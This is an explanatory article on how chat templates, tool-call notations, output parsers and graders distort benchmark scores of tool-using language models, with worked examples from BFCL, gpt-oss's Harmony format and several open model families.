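# How prompt templates and tool-call syntax distort evaluations of tool-using language models

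## How does a model's text become a tool call and then a score?

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and can only continue it by writing more tokens. It cannot check the weather or query a database itself, so a developer describes functions that do these things. To use a function, the model writes text that names it and gives its arguments. This text is a tool call, also known as a function call. An ordinary program then reads the call and runs the function.

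Evaluations of tool use, such as the widely used Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), measure how well a model picks functions and fills in their arguments. Developers train different model families to read tool definitions in different layouts and write tool calls in different notations, so every evaluation needs code that formats its questions for the model and converts the replies into a form a grader can compare. Mistakes in that code lower scores, and a low score looks the same whether the model or the code was at fault.

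### From a function to a prompt

The weather example in Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to the company's Transformers library for running open models, contains nearly every step of this process. It starts with two dummy Python functions, one for the current temperature at a location in a chosen unit (it always returns 22) and one for the wind speed.

The model never receives the code of these functions. It receives a JSON schema for each one: a description of the function's name, purpose and arguments in JSON, a common text notation for structured data. Transformers generates the schema from the function's name, its type annotations and its documentation comment. For the temperature function it looks roughly like this, with the descriptions shortened:

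```
{
  "type": "function",
  "function": {
    "name": "get_current_temperature",
    "description": "Current temperature at a location",
    "parameters": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "location": {"type": "string", "description": "City, Country"},
        "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
      },
      "required": ["location", "unit"]
    }
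  }
}
```

The descriptions can affect a model's score. In the example, the model writes "Paris, France" where the user wrote only "Paris". *Tool Use, Unified* (Hugging Face, 2024) attributes this to the format that the argument's description recommends. A benchmark author who omits that hint but still expects "Paris, France" will fail models for a reasonable guess.

The message list comes next, and here it has two messages. Each message has a role, which identifies the speaker, and some content. The first has the role "system" and contains the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. The instructions here are to answer weather queries in the unit people use in the place being asked about. The second has the role "user" and contains the question "Hey, what's the temperature in Paris right now?"

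A model that continues token sequences cannot take a list of records as input, so the chat template, a small program specific to the model, turns the messages and tool schemas into one string. Much of what it adds is control tokens, which are reserved markers that show where each message begins and ends and whose message it is. In outline, the string for the weather request starts with a marker that opens the system turn, followed by the tool schemas and the developer's instructions as text, and a marker that closes the turn. The user's question comes next, between the same kind of markers. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

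That last marker is the generation prompt. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. It is also easy to duplicate control tokens, which hurts performance. This happens when one piece of code applies the template and another adds the start and end markers again. The guide compares two chat models built on the same Mistral-7B base but using different control tokens. It warns that the wrong tokens would make either model drastically worse, but doesn't quantify the effect.

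A model's native format is the template and tool-call syntax that it learned in training. An evaluator can instead use a prompted format, which describes a different syntax in ordinary instructions, such as "reply with a JSON object that has the keys *name* and *arguments*". This lets the evaluator use the same syntax for every model, but it also gives the model the second task of following an instruction about notation while it works out which function to call.

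### From text to an answer

Given the weather prompt, the guide's example model (Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Nous Research) writes an opening tag that contains the words "tool_call", then one line of JSON, then a closing tag and an end-of-turn marker. The line of JSON is:

```
{"arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}, "name": "get_current_temperature"}
```

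So far the model has only written a request for the temperature, and other software must carry it out. First, a tool-call parser, the code that finds tool calls in raw output and turns them into structured data, strips the tags and reads the JSON. It produces a record with a function name and two named arguments, which a program can act on without processing the tags.

The program then runs the function, gets 22, and adds two messages to the history. The first has the role "assistant" and contains the parsed call, and the second has the role "tool" and contains the result as the string "22". The history includes the call because "22" means little without it. On a server, the result also carries the identifier of its call, as in the weather example of Hugging Face's *Serve CLI*. With a server, the program also sends the complete history with every request, because the server doesn't keep it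 between requests.

The chat template therefore runs a second time, on four messages, and has to write the earlier call back into the model's notation. This step can introduce small mismatches. For example, OpenAI's interface stores a call as a JSON string, but Transformers expects a structured record, and Hugging Face warns that passing the string may cause errors or "strange model behavior". If this works, the model reads the longer prompt and writes its final answer: "The temperature in Paris, France right now is 22°C."

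A handler is the model-specific code in an evaluation that builds the prompt, queries the model and converts the output to a common form. BFCL has many handlers. The harness is the whole program around the model, which supplies the tools, runs the calls, returns the results and controls when the run stops.

### Why the way back is harder

Writing a known structure out as text is easy to standardise. A model's developer ships a template with it, and everyone else passes the same message list and schemas to whichever template they have. *Tool Use, Unified*, from August 2024, announced a single interface of this kind for tools. It covered models from Mistral, Cohere, Nous Research and Meta's Llama family, some of which had previously required JSON schemas and others Python function headers.

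The announcement also contained a section on "the regrettable disunity of response formats". Templates hid the differences between models' input formats, but each model still wrote tool calls in its own notation, and each user still had to write a few lines of code to read them. Hugging Face thought this would usually be easy, requiring only loading some JSON or at worst a simple text search. That is reasonable for one developer using one model. But an evaluation of fifty models needs correct parsing code for every notation they use, and an error in that code may go unnoticed.

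By the first release candidate of Transformers version 5, in December 2025, the library had a function named `parse_response` that takes raw output and returns a finished message. Hugging Face's *Response Parsing* shows why the function needs model-specific information. The model gpt-oss writes the function's name in a header and only the arguments as JSON, with its reasoning in a separate block before them. A parser built for the Hermes notation would look for a single JSON object containing both the name and the arguments, and would find none. Each tokenizer (the component that converts between text and tokens) could therefore carry a response schema, which outlines the finished message and attaches a search pattern to each part. If the tokenizer had no schema, `parse_response` raised an error.

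Version 5.15.0 of the transformers library, released on 10 August 2026, deprecated the response schema, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), and the documentation switched to its successor, the response template. Hugging Face (2026) defines the template in the library's source code as a set of named fields, such as one for reasoning and one for tool calls. A field normally has an opening marker, a closing marker and a rule for reading the text between them. At most one field may lack an opening marker, and that field collects any text the other fields don't capture.

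Some chat templates write the start of the assistant's message, such as a marker that opens a reasoning block, so a parser that reads only the model's generated text would miss it. The new parser takes the whole conversation and cuts it at a "start anchor", the marker that begins the latest assistant message. If it cannot find the anchor, it logs a note and parses everything.

The same August release made the parser use the tool's schema to assign types to arguments. This helps with notations that write values as bare text, where the number 5 and the string "5" look the same. A strict grader treats them as different answers.

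All this reduces the asymmetry but doesn't eliminate it, because a response template helps only if someone has written one for the model. In the version 5.13 guide to its own server, Hugging Face listed only Qwen and Gemma 4 as families whose tool calls worked out of the box. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, can now read response templates too, but in November 2026 it listed about two dozen model-specific parsers alongside the one for response templates, including three for successive versions of DeepSeek.

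### The score, and what a zero means

Suppose now that the Paris question is an item in a benchmark. The simplest grader has a reference call, here the temperature function with "Paris, France" and "celsius", and gives 1 if the parsed call matches it and 0 if not. (Other graders run the call, or check the final answer.) For an item with messages *m*, tool definitions *d* and reference *r*, the result is

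```
item score = G( P( M( T(m, d) ) ), r )
```

where T is the chat template, M the model, P the parser and G the grader. The benchmark score is the average over all items. People quote that average as a property of M, yet three of the four functions in the formula are somebody else's code.

A bad parser P extracts the wrong result from the model's output but leaves the output itself unchanged, so anyone who kept the raw text can parse it again and correct the score. A bad template T changes what the model writes. The evaluator then has to run the model again, because the saved text doesn't show what the model would have written under the right template.

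A confound is a factor that varies along with whatever is being compared and also affects the result, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. For example, if an evaluation gives two models the first one's native format, the gap between their scores reflects both ability and familiarity with that format. A format artefact is a difference in score caused by the template, syntax or parser rather than by the ability being measured. It can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model makes the right call on 90 of 100 items but the parser drops 20 of those calls, while a second model makes the right call on 80 and the parser reads them all. The published scores are then 70 for the first model and 80 for the second.

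Whether a syntax failure counts as an artefact depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Somebody whose product requires one fixed, unusual syntax has good reason to count failures to follow it, but the same failures are artefacts when the claim is about which model is better at choosing tools.

A single zero can therefore have several causes. Here are five ways the Paris item might go, with a parser that expects the Hermes tags in every row but the last:

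| What the model writes | What the grader receives | Item score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature call, in the expected tags | The temperature call | 1 | Success |
| A wind-speed call, in the expected tags | A wind-speed call | 0 | Wrong action |
| "I have no access to live weather data." | No call | 0 | Wrong action |
| `get_current_temperature(location="Paris, France", unit="celsius")`, as a line of Python | No call | 0 | Right action, unexpected form |
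| The temperature call in its native tags, on a server with no parser set | No call | 0 | Right action and form, lost by the software |

The grader does not distinguish between the last three rows, even though one model did not use a tool it had and the other two requested the correct temperature in the correct city.

Software often makes this worse by failing quietly. Transformers' original `parse_response` raised an error when it had no schema for a model, which was hard to overlook. By contrast, if no tool parser is configured, vLLM's server returns an empty list of calls and passes the model's text along as an ordinary reply. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training models, also falls back to plain text when it cannot parse a malformed call. Both choices are sensible for a chat application, where a user would rather see odd text than a crash, but in an evaluation they can make a parsing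 problem look as if the model never tried to call a tool.

Evaluators can disagree about whether a case belongs in the fourth row or the fifth. If the prompt clearly specified tagged JSON and the model wrote Python, the model failed to follow an instruction, which is a real weakness but a different one from choosing the wrong tool. If the prompt specified no format and the model used the notation its developer trained it to use, the evaluator should have had a parser for that notation. Telling these cases apart requires the exact input string as well as the raw output.

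The template can also cause failures in the "wrong action" rows. A model that receives its tool definitions in an unfamiliar layout may overlook them and reply that it has no weather data, or it may pick the wrong function, and both are genuine wrong actions. Reading transcripts is enough to find calls that the parser lost, but to find wrong actions caused by the template, the evaluator has to run the same item again in the model's native format and see whether the answer changes.

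## Why does each model family expect its own prompt and syntax?

The Hermes notation in the Paris example is one of many. Suppose the weather assistant also has a function called `get_forecast`, which takes a place and a number of days, and the user asks for a three-day forecast for Paris. The resulting call is shown below in the formats of gpt-oss (two open models that OpenAI released in August 2025), DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.1 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and Qwen3.5 from Alibaba. Words in capitals stand for markers. Most of the line breaks are only for readability, but Qwen's are part of the format.

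```
gpt-oss
CHANNEL commentary to=functions.get_forecast CONSTRAIN json
MESSAGE {"location": "Paris, France", "days": 3} CALL

DeepSeek-V4
CALLS
INVOKE(name="get_forecast")
PARAMETER(name="location", string="true") Paris, France END-PARAMETER
PARAMETER(name="days", string="false") 3 END-PARAMETER
END-INVOKE
END-CALLS

GLM-5.1
CALL get_forecast
KEY location END-KEY VALUE Paris, France END-VALUE
KEY days END-KEY VALUE 3 END-VALUE
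END-CALL

Kimi K3
OPEN tools SEP
OPEN call tool="get_forecast" index="1" SEP
OPEN argument key="location" type="string" SEP Paris, France CLOSE argument SEP
OPEN argument key="days" type="number" SEP 3 CLOSE argument SEP
CLOSE call SEP
CLOSE tools SEP

Qwen3.5
CALL
FUNCTION(get_forecast)
PARAMETER(location)
Paris, France
END-PARAMETER
PARAMETER(days)
3
END-PARAMETER
END-FUNCTION
END-CALL
```

Only gpt-oss writes the arguments as a single JSON object. The other four give each argument its own block and leave text unquoted, so a parser needs another way to tell text from numbers. DeepSeek-V4 uses a true-or-false attribute, which vLLM's *deepseek_v4_encoding* writes into every parameter. Kimi K3 labels each argument with its type, and vLLM's parser uses the label to decode the value. GLM-5.1 has neither. Its official template, in a version that Jared Wen committed, writes text unquoted and everything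 else as JSON. Qwen3.5's syntax, which *Reframe* (2026) reproduces in an appendix, has no type labels either. For GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5, a parser has to look up the type in the tool's schema.

The formats also differ in how they handle several calls at once. Kimi K3 numbers its calls inside a shared block. The open model Apertus 1.5 writes them as elements of one JSON array, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). DeepSeek-V4 puts several unnumbered calls in a block. Its tool results carry neither a tool name nor an identifier, according to the documentation of a Go library on pkg.go.dev, so the harness must return results in the order of the calls. If it fetches forecasts for Paris and London in parallel and returns them in the order they finish, the model could take London's weather for Paris's.

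Tool-call syntax can differ between models in the same family, so the family's name isn't enough to choose a parser. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing* assigns Qwen2.5 and the general Qwen3 models to the Hermes parser, but Qwen3-Coder and Qwen3.5 to one for XML-like blocks. Kimi K2 put all of a call's arguments in one JSON object, as vllm-mlx's *kimi_tool_parser* shows, while K3 puts each argument in its own typed block. The outer marker around DeepSeek-V3.2's calls contains "function_calls", and V4's contains "tool_calls".

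The official version of a format can also be hard to determine. The developers of GLM-5.3-Flash changed its template after release and asked early users to download it again, in a notice on Hugging Face titled *chat template update*. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with Python code that builds the prompt, but no template in Jinja, the language that most serving software reads. The company Unsloth uploaded a substitute within hours. A contributor to the model's page found that the substitute produced a different prompt from Moonshot's code for every conversation that declared tools.

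### OpenAI's Harmony format

The gpt-oss format, called Harmony, differs most from the rest because it splits what other formats treat as one reply into several messages. Each message from the model has a channel. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists three: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for function calls and "final" for the answer that the user sees. A function call also includes a recipient, `to=functions.get_forecast` in the listing, and can specify that its content is JSON. The model can also use the commentary channel for a short preamble telling the user about the calls to come.

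On the way in, Harmony has a system message for the model's identity, its reasoning effort and any built-in tools, and a separate developer message for instructions and custom functions. If instructions conflict, OpenAI trained the models to rank system above developer, developer above user, and both model output and tool results below that. Function declarations resemble the programming language TypeScript:

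```
namespace functions {
// Gets the forecast for a place.
type get_forecast = (_: {
// City and country
location: string,
days?: number,
}) => any;
}
```

OpenAI (2025) warns in its Harmony library documentation that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without the Harmony format. But a user on the gpt-oss-120b page found that the template there departed from OpenAI's guide in several ways. The template put any text before a tool call into the analysis channel, which turned a preamble meant for the user into private reasoning. It also kept old reasoning that the guide seemed to say should be discarded, and it omitted the marker for JSON.

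The template's maintainer replied that the template followed the output of OpenAI's library because the specification had been changing. Dominik Kundel of OpenAI explained that function calls tend to have the JSON marker while calls to built-in tools don't, so the library adds it only when the programmer asks. Another user had noticed a mismatch in the marker that ends earlier replies, and Kundel found that the guide was wrong and the library was right. So for at least some months, an evaluator who wanted gpt-oss's native format had a guide, a library and a template that differed in small ways.

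### How training fixes a format

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. The probability of a complete call is the product of these:

```
P(call | prompt) = P(t1 | prompt) × P(t2 | prompt, t1) × P(t3 | prompt, t1, t2) × ...
```

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations to raise the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If every example call opens with the same marker, that marker becomes the most likely token wherever the conversation calls for a tool, and the token that usually follows it becomes the most likely next one. The association is stronger when the marker is a reserved control token, because that token occurs only where the developer put it, while a brace or the word "function" also occurs in millions of unrelated documents.

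Reinforcement learning strengthens the habit. The model writes its own attempts, a harness runs the calls, and attempts that solve the task earn a reward. A call that the harness can't parse does nothing, so attempts in other notations rarely succeed. Training therefore reinforces the right choice of tool and the expected notation together.

The model has to overcome this wherever the prompted format differs from its old notation. A capable model usually does, but a long task contains many calls, and each is a chance to slip. If a model slips into its old notation on 1% of calls, independently each time, the chance of at least one slip in 50 calls is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

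### Why developers choose differently

Rémi Louf, whose company dottxt works on structured generation, notes on his blog The Typical Set that developers choose a call format when they train a model, and that nothing obliges them to share a convention. Developers also have practical reasons to choose different formats.

One reason tool-call syntaxes differ is that code is awkward to write in JSON. JSON text must escape quotation marks and line breaks, so a model calling a Python tool has to write `print("hello")` as `"print(\"hello\")"`, and a 200-line program becomes a single line full of backslashes. One missing backslash can invalidate the whole call. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, says its XML-based format reduced escaping failures and tool-call errors in the developer's experiments, but gives no figures.

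Unescaped text can also cause parsing errors. If an argument contains the marker that closes arguments, vLLM's parser for Kimi K3 ends the argument there. This is rare in weather queries, but it could happen when a coding agent edits the source code of a tool-call parser.

According to vLLM's *kimi k3* code, K3's structural markers are special tokens, while text from users and tools becomes ordinary tokens. A web page in the input therefore can't imitate a marker by containing its characters. The output parser, however, works on decoded text, where a marker looks identical to ordinary text with the same characters.

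The number of tokens matters too, because tool definitions take up space in every prompt. The developers of the open K2-Horizon models compared three layouts on 771,000 training samples with tools and found that Markdown needed 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON, and XML 15.2% fewer (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). The savings were only about 7% for tools longer than 1,000 tokens. Compression can also lose information. In one airline-reservation tool, a passenger argument referred to a shared definition whose fields were missing from the compact layout.

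Streaming, in which a server sends text to the user while the model is still writing, is easier when markers indicate what comes next. vLLM's K3 parser can forward the reply as it arrives and hold back each tool call until its block closes. If the text so far ends in what might be the start of a marker, the parser waits for more text.

Finally, developers want to keep reasoning separate from action, but they do so in different ways. DeepSeek-V4 must finish its reasoning before any call. Qwen3.5's prompt allows reasoning in plain language before a call but not after it. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes how Meta's model addresses each message to a recipient: itself for private reasoning, a tool for a call, or the user for an answer. Apertus 1.5's template permits calls in the middle of reasoning, but the serving software at launch supported tool calling and reasoning only separately, so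 evaluations run through that software could not test the two together.

### System prompts and earlier reasoning

A template can also add text that the evaluator didn't write and remove parts of the model's output. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) compares Qwen3's template with those of Qwen2.5 and QwQ, an earlier reasoning model from the same developer.

Qwen2.5's template had a default system prompt that named the model and its maker, Alibaba Cloud, and described it as a helpful assistant. Qwen3's template has no default, so when an evaluation supplies no system message, only Qwen2.5 receives one. Apertus 1.5 has two templates that handle a missing system message differently. The base template renders an empty system block, while the one released for inference inserts a short text that names the model and the kinds of input it handles.

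QwQ's template opened a reasoning block at the start of every reply, which forced the model to reason. Qwen3 lets the developer switch reasoning off. The template then writes an empty reasoning block into the prompt, and the model continues as if it had already finished reasoning. With the switch on, the model may or may not reason. Such switches don't always keep working in a new version. A user on Hugging Face reported that GLM-5.2 accepted the same setting but that GLM-5.3 still wrote reasoning-style text with the switch off.

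To decide which earlier reasoning to keep, Qwen3's template finds the latest message from a real user, skipping tool results. It keeps the reasoning in every model message after that point and deletes the reasoning before it. In the forecast example, the model can still read why it called the function when it continues after getting the result. Once the user asks a new question, the template removes all the reasoning about Paris.

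Other families handle past reasoning differently. OpenAI tells gpt-oss users to remove reasoning from past turns. DeepSeek-V3.2 discarded it whenever a new user message arrived, which forced the model to reconstruct its progress. DeepSeek-V4 therefore keeps all reasoning in conversations with tools, even across user messages, but still discards it in conversations without tools.

A harness can accidentally trigger the wrong rule. Some agent programs, such as Terminus, deliver tool results as user messages. *DeepSeek-V4* cautions that these programs may not activate the rule for tools, and recommends using non-reasoning models with them. Mismatched message roles can also cause errors. Harmony expects custom functions in a developer message, but Kimi K3's code silently skips any message with that role, so the model never receives the instructions in it.

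Qwen3's template also fixed an encoding problem by checking whether the arguments of past calls are already JSON text before converting them to JSON. Earlier templates converted them regardless, so `{"days": 3}` could become `"{\"days\": 3}"`. A model that reads the doubly encoded form in its own history may well imitate it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a comparable fault with Kimi K2, where empty content appeared in the prompt as a fragment of code.

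### What gpt-oss calls when it has no tools

Training can teach a model to expect particular tool names as well as a particular notation. The clearest evidence comes from *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026), an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss-20b with tools. As of March 2026, to Mavrin's knowledge, nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced them, because the company had disclosed neither the exact tools nor the harness. Scores for the larger gpt-oss-120b suggest that these details might matter a great deal. OpenAI reported 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in software projects, but the official leaderboard listed 26% with an open-source harness.

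The logs of that leaderboard run contained 860 calls to `apply_patch`, a tool that the harness had not defined. The model called it each time it edited a file. `apply_patch` is the file-editing tool of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the model was not making up a tool, although the calls look like hallucination. When Mavrin supplied the tool, the failures stopped. Claude models have a related tendency to add invented fields to an edit tool.

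To find other tools the model had learned in training, Mavrin gave it 651 passages of reasoning from agent logs, with no tool definitions, and recorded which tools it tried to call. It most often tried `container.exec`, which runs shell commands (4.8% of cases), `repo_browser.print_tree`, which lists files (3.4%), and `repo_browser.apply_patch` (1.2%).

Asking the model directly was less reliable. Across 160 answers, it listed more than 170 different tools in the `repo_browser` group, most of them invented. Mavrin therefore kept only the tools that the model also called without being asked. In 1,201 samples with no tools defined, it called `print_tree` 101 times but never called `write_file`, which had appeared in 7.5% of its lists. The evidence for `open_file` is weaker, since it appeared in 44.4% of lists but was called only three times. To find the arguments, Mavrin told the model to call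 each tool by name and counted how often it filled in each parameter. For `print_tree`, it gave a path every time and a depth in 99% of calls.

Defining the recovered tools made the model call them much more often. Calls to `print_tree` rose from 29.4% to 98.6% on prompts that asked the model to explore a project, calls to the search tool rose from 3.8% to 58.8% on search prompts, and calls to `open_file` rose from 1.2% to 21.2% on prompts to read code. The model called the tools reliably when they were defined in the system message, but not when they were defined in the developer message, where OpenAI's guide puts functions. Harmony keeps built-in tools in the system message, so the model may have learned to expect the definitions there.

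Mavrin also avoided Chat Completions, OpenAI's widely copied interface for exchanging messages with a model. Its assistant messages typically have one text field and a list of tool calls, while a single Harmony turn can hold private reasoning, a preamble for the user and a call, each on its own channel. If a server merges the reasoning and the preamble into one text field, the template can't reliably separate them when it builds the next prompt and may put text on the wrong channel, as it did when it put preambles on the analysis channel. Mavrin found no serving program with a native Harmony interface.

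The replacement harness builds on mini-swe-agent, a small open-source coding agent. The harness starts with a system message that lists the tools, a developer message with instructions and a user message with the task. It converts these to tokens with OpenAI's library, sends the tokens to the model and decodes the reply with the same library. It then reads the tool's name from the reply's recipient field, runs the call in an isolated container and appends the result. A message on the final channel ends the run. After a malformed call, the harness lets the model try again, up to ten times.

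| Test for gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) with tools, medium reasoning | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

The close agreement is strong evidence that the published scores were real and that the right harness is enough to reach them. It is less clear how much each change contributed, because Mavrin introduced the tools, the message format and the retries together and reports no score for gpt-oss-20b in a generic harness. The 26% score is for the larger model, which Mavrin did not rerun, so treating its 36-point gap as the expected loss from a mismatched harness is an extrapolation. The comparison is also inexact. In the high-reasoning runs, Mavrin retried tasks that overflowed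 the model's context window until the agent finished. Mavrin also ran all 500 tasks, while OpenAI's model card describes SWE-bench runs on a subset of 477.

### Training on many formats

Developers can reduce a model's dependence on one format by training it on several. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) argues that models trained with a single tool template often overfit to it and become less reliable under others. The model's developers varied the format of tool declarations, calls and results in the training data. With the amount of data and the training recipe held fixed, the SWE-bench Verified score rose as the number of templates increased. This is the best evidence for the approach because it separates the effect of variety from that of quantity. Format still matters, though. In a test of following the call formats of different coding tools, the model averaged 92.7 across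 five settings but scored 83 in the weakest.

K2-Horizon's developers combined three ways of declaring tools (JSON, XML and Markdown) with three ways of writing calls (JSON, XML and XML with types), which made nine configurations, but half the training used plain XML calls. Muse Glimmer's training varied the wrapping of tool results, from XML to arrows and hashtags, so that the model would work with different harnesses.

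NVIDIA found that the accuracy of early checkpoints of its Nemotron models changed by as much as 15 percentage points when only the wording of a question's instructions changed. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) reports that mixing examples with varied instructions into the training data, where they made up 75% of the prompts, roughly halved this sensitivity in Nemotron 3 Nano. The examples varied in phrasing and answer format, not tool syntax, so they provide only indirect evidence about tool calls.

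*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) comes closer to tool calling. It changes the interface in BFCL questions, for example by reordering tools or adding near-duplicates and typos, and measures how much accuracy falls. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small model already trained for tool use, standard post-training reduced this drop only from 10.2 to 8.4 points. Training on altered interfaces worked better, and adding a penalty for answering differently when only the interface had changed improved results further. The penalty's clearest benefit, between 2 and 3 points, was on alterations unlike any in training.

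Some developers prefer to train on a single format. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of training agents in several stages, argues that a model which must learn many notations for the same operation gets a fragmented training signal, and that its skills then transfer less well between tasks. Its developers converted all their data to Qwen3's JSON template and discarded calls that they couldn't parse. Using one format is reasonable for a model that will always run in one harness. But an unfamiliar format would probably lower that model's score more than Qwen3-Coder-Next's, so an evaluator can't correct for format by adding the same number of points to every score.

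## How do handlers bring different outputs into one form?

BFCL's handlers convert every model's notation into one format, a plain list of function names and arguments, and the grader receives only that list.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), presents a benchmark that tests single calls, several calls at once and longer tasks. It grades calls mainly by comparing their structure with a reference. Because the grader doesn't have to run every tool, Patil and colleagues could extend the benchmark to thousands of functions.

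*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the kinds of question. A simple question offers one function, a multiple question offers several functions but only one fits, and a parallel question needs several calls to one function. An irrelevance question offers only functions that don't fit, so the model should call none of them. In multi-turn conversations, the harness runs the calls on simulated programs that keep track of earlier changes.

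### Function-calling mode and prompting mode

In function-calling mode, BFCL provides tools in the model's native format. For a model accessed through a company's API, such as GPT-4o, the handler puts the tool definitions in the request's `tools` field, and the company's software formats them for the model. In prompting mode, the handler describes the functions in the system prompt and asks for calls in BFCL's own notation, a list of Python-style calls. The same model can have two leaderboard entries, labelled "FC" and "Prompt".

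*How to Add New Models*, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard's guide for contributors, explains that handlers for open models the evaluator runs locally implement only the prompting methods, to keep the code readable. A local model that supports both function calling and prompting therefore gets two handlers, as Qwen does. The function-calling handler writes out the model's native prompt as a string, including the tools, and never uses a `tools` field. For these models, "FC" describes the format of the prompt, not how the request was made.

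Function-calling mode can mean something different in other software. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (May 2026) ran BFCL through EvalScope, a library that wraps the original benchmark code. In function-calling mode, the inference server applied the template and parsed the output, so the evaluators had to choose a vLLM parser for each model. For models that supported both modes, the paper reports the better result.

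### From a reply to a list

In a local handler, `_format_prompt` builds the string for the model. BFCL sends the string to the server, and another method extracts the model's reply from the server's response. `decode_ast` can then convert the reply into the list that the grader compares with the reference, and `decode_execute` can convert it into calls written as lines of Python, which the harness can run in multi-turn conversations.

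Suppose three models answer the earlier request for a three-day forecast for Paris. One writes JSON, one writes an XML-like block (with words in capitals again standing for markers), and one follows BFCL's prompting-mode notation:

```
JSON
{"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "days": 3}}

XML-like
FUNCTION(get_forecast)
PARAMETER(location) Paris, France END-PARAMETER
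PARAMETER(days) 3 END-PARAMETER
END-FUNCTION

Python-style
[get_forecast(location="Paris, France", days=3)]
```

The JSON decoder loads the object and files the arguments under the function's name. The XML-like decoder cuts the text at the markers, which leaves it with two pieces of text, "Paris, France" and "3". It then uses the tool's schema to turn the second into an integer. The Python-style decoder uses a parser for the Python language. All three should return the same list:

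```
[{"get_forecast": {"location": "Paris, France", "days": 3}}]
```

For a multi-turn item, `decode_execute` would return this instead:

```
["get_forecast(location='Paris, France',days=3)"]
```

The decoders aren't interchangeable. The JSON reply is also valid Python, but as a dictionary rather than a function call, so the Python-style decoder raises an error. That decoder also raises an error for "I have no access to live weather data." In Llama Stack's *feat*, a code change that added BFCL version 3 to a Meta toolkit, the scorer labels both replies "decoder_failed".

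### Matching by abstract syntax tree

An abstract syntax tree represents a piece of code as nested parts and leaves out spacing and punctuation. The tree for the Python-style call looks roughly like this:

```
CALL
  function: get_forecast
  argument location: text "Paris, France"
  argument days: number 3
```

The decoder walks through the tree and copies its parts into the list. Extra spaces, single quotation marks or a different order of arguments don't affect the result. Handlers convert JSON and XML-like replies into the list without building a Python tree, but the checker then treats them the same way.

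On the other side of the comparison is a reference that gives several acceptable values for each argument. For the forecast it might be:

```
{"get_forecast": {"location": ["Paris, France", "Paris"], "days": [3]}}
```

The checker in Meta's port first looks for the function's name and then for every required argument. It rejects any argument that the schema or the reference doesn't contain, and it compares the type and value of the rest. Failing any of these checks gives a score of zero. If the reference lists an empty string among an argument's values, the model may leave that argument out. When a question needs several calls, the number of calls must also be right. The ordinary parallel check ignores their order. It takes each reference call in turn and looks for a match among the model's calls that it hasn't already matched.

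The checker is strict about types. If a model writes `days="3"` for an integer parameter, it gets a zero and an error message listing the expected type as integer and the actual type as string. A decimal 3.0 also fails. An integer passes where the schema specifies a decimal number, because Python routinely makes that conversion.

The checker compares text much more loosely. It ignores capitalization, spaces and several punctuation marks, so "paris france" matches "Paris, France". Full stops are among the ignored marks, so "1.5" also matches "15" when the argument is text.

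Some type errors come from the notation. Python spells its truth values `True` and `False`, while JSON uses lower case. If a model writes `include_stats=true` in a Python-style call, Llama Stack's parser treats `true` as a variable name and stores it as text. The call then fails the type check although the model chose the right value. The parser also accepts simple arithmetic that a JSON parser would reject, so `days=1+2` becomes 3. Python allows calls without argument names, such as `get_forecast("Paris, France", 3)`, but the parser drops both values and the checker reports a missing argument. BFCL's prompt asks for named arguments, so the model is at fault for that last failure.

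### Dots in function names

Many functions in BFCL have a dot in their name, such as `soccer.get_last_match`. OpenAI's interface accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, so the handler sends the name as `soccer_get_last_match` and the model returns it in that form. The reference answer still has the dot, so without a correction the model would fail every such question for using the name it was given.

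BFCL's checker solved this by changing the reference name for certain models. Its old code listed 39 model names whose references needed their dots replaced, and anyone who added a model with the same restriction had to remember to add it to the list. Llama Stack's *factor in diff review comments* shows this code being deleted from Meta's port. BFCL has since replaced the list with `underscore_to_dot`, a setting in each model's configuration. The name is misleading, because the contributor guide says the setting turns dots into underscores.

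EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* describes the setting as doing the reverse, converting underscores to dots, and turns it on by default. Its defaults also treat the model as supporting function calling. An evaluator who switches to prompting mode but leaves the name setting on could get the opposite problem, where the model copies the dotted name from its prompt but the checker compares it with a name that has underscores.

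### The dispute over Llama 3.1

On 30 December 2024 a user, Aktsvigun (2024), in *[BFCL] Bug with open-source models*, reported that BFCL's function-calling results for open models looked wrong, pointing to two models from Meta. Llama 3.1 70B ranked 30th in prompting mode and 76th in function-calling mode, one place below the smaller 8B model, which ranked 44th and 75th. GPT-4o, by contrast, ranked 3rd in prompting mode and 2nd in function-calling mode. Aktsvigun blamed the implementation, because BFCL's requests for open models never used the `tools` field.

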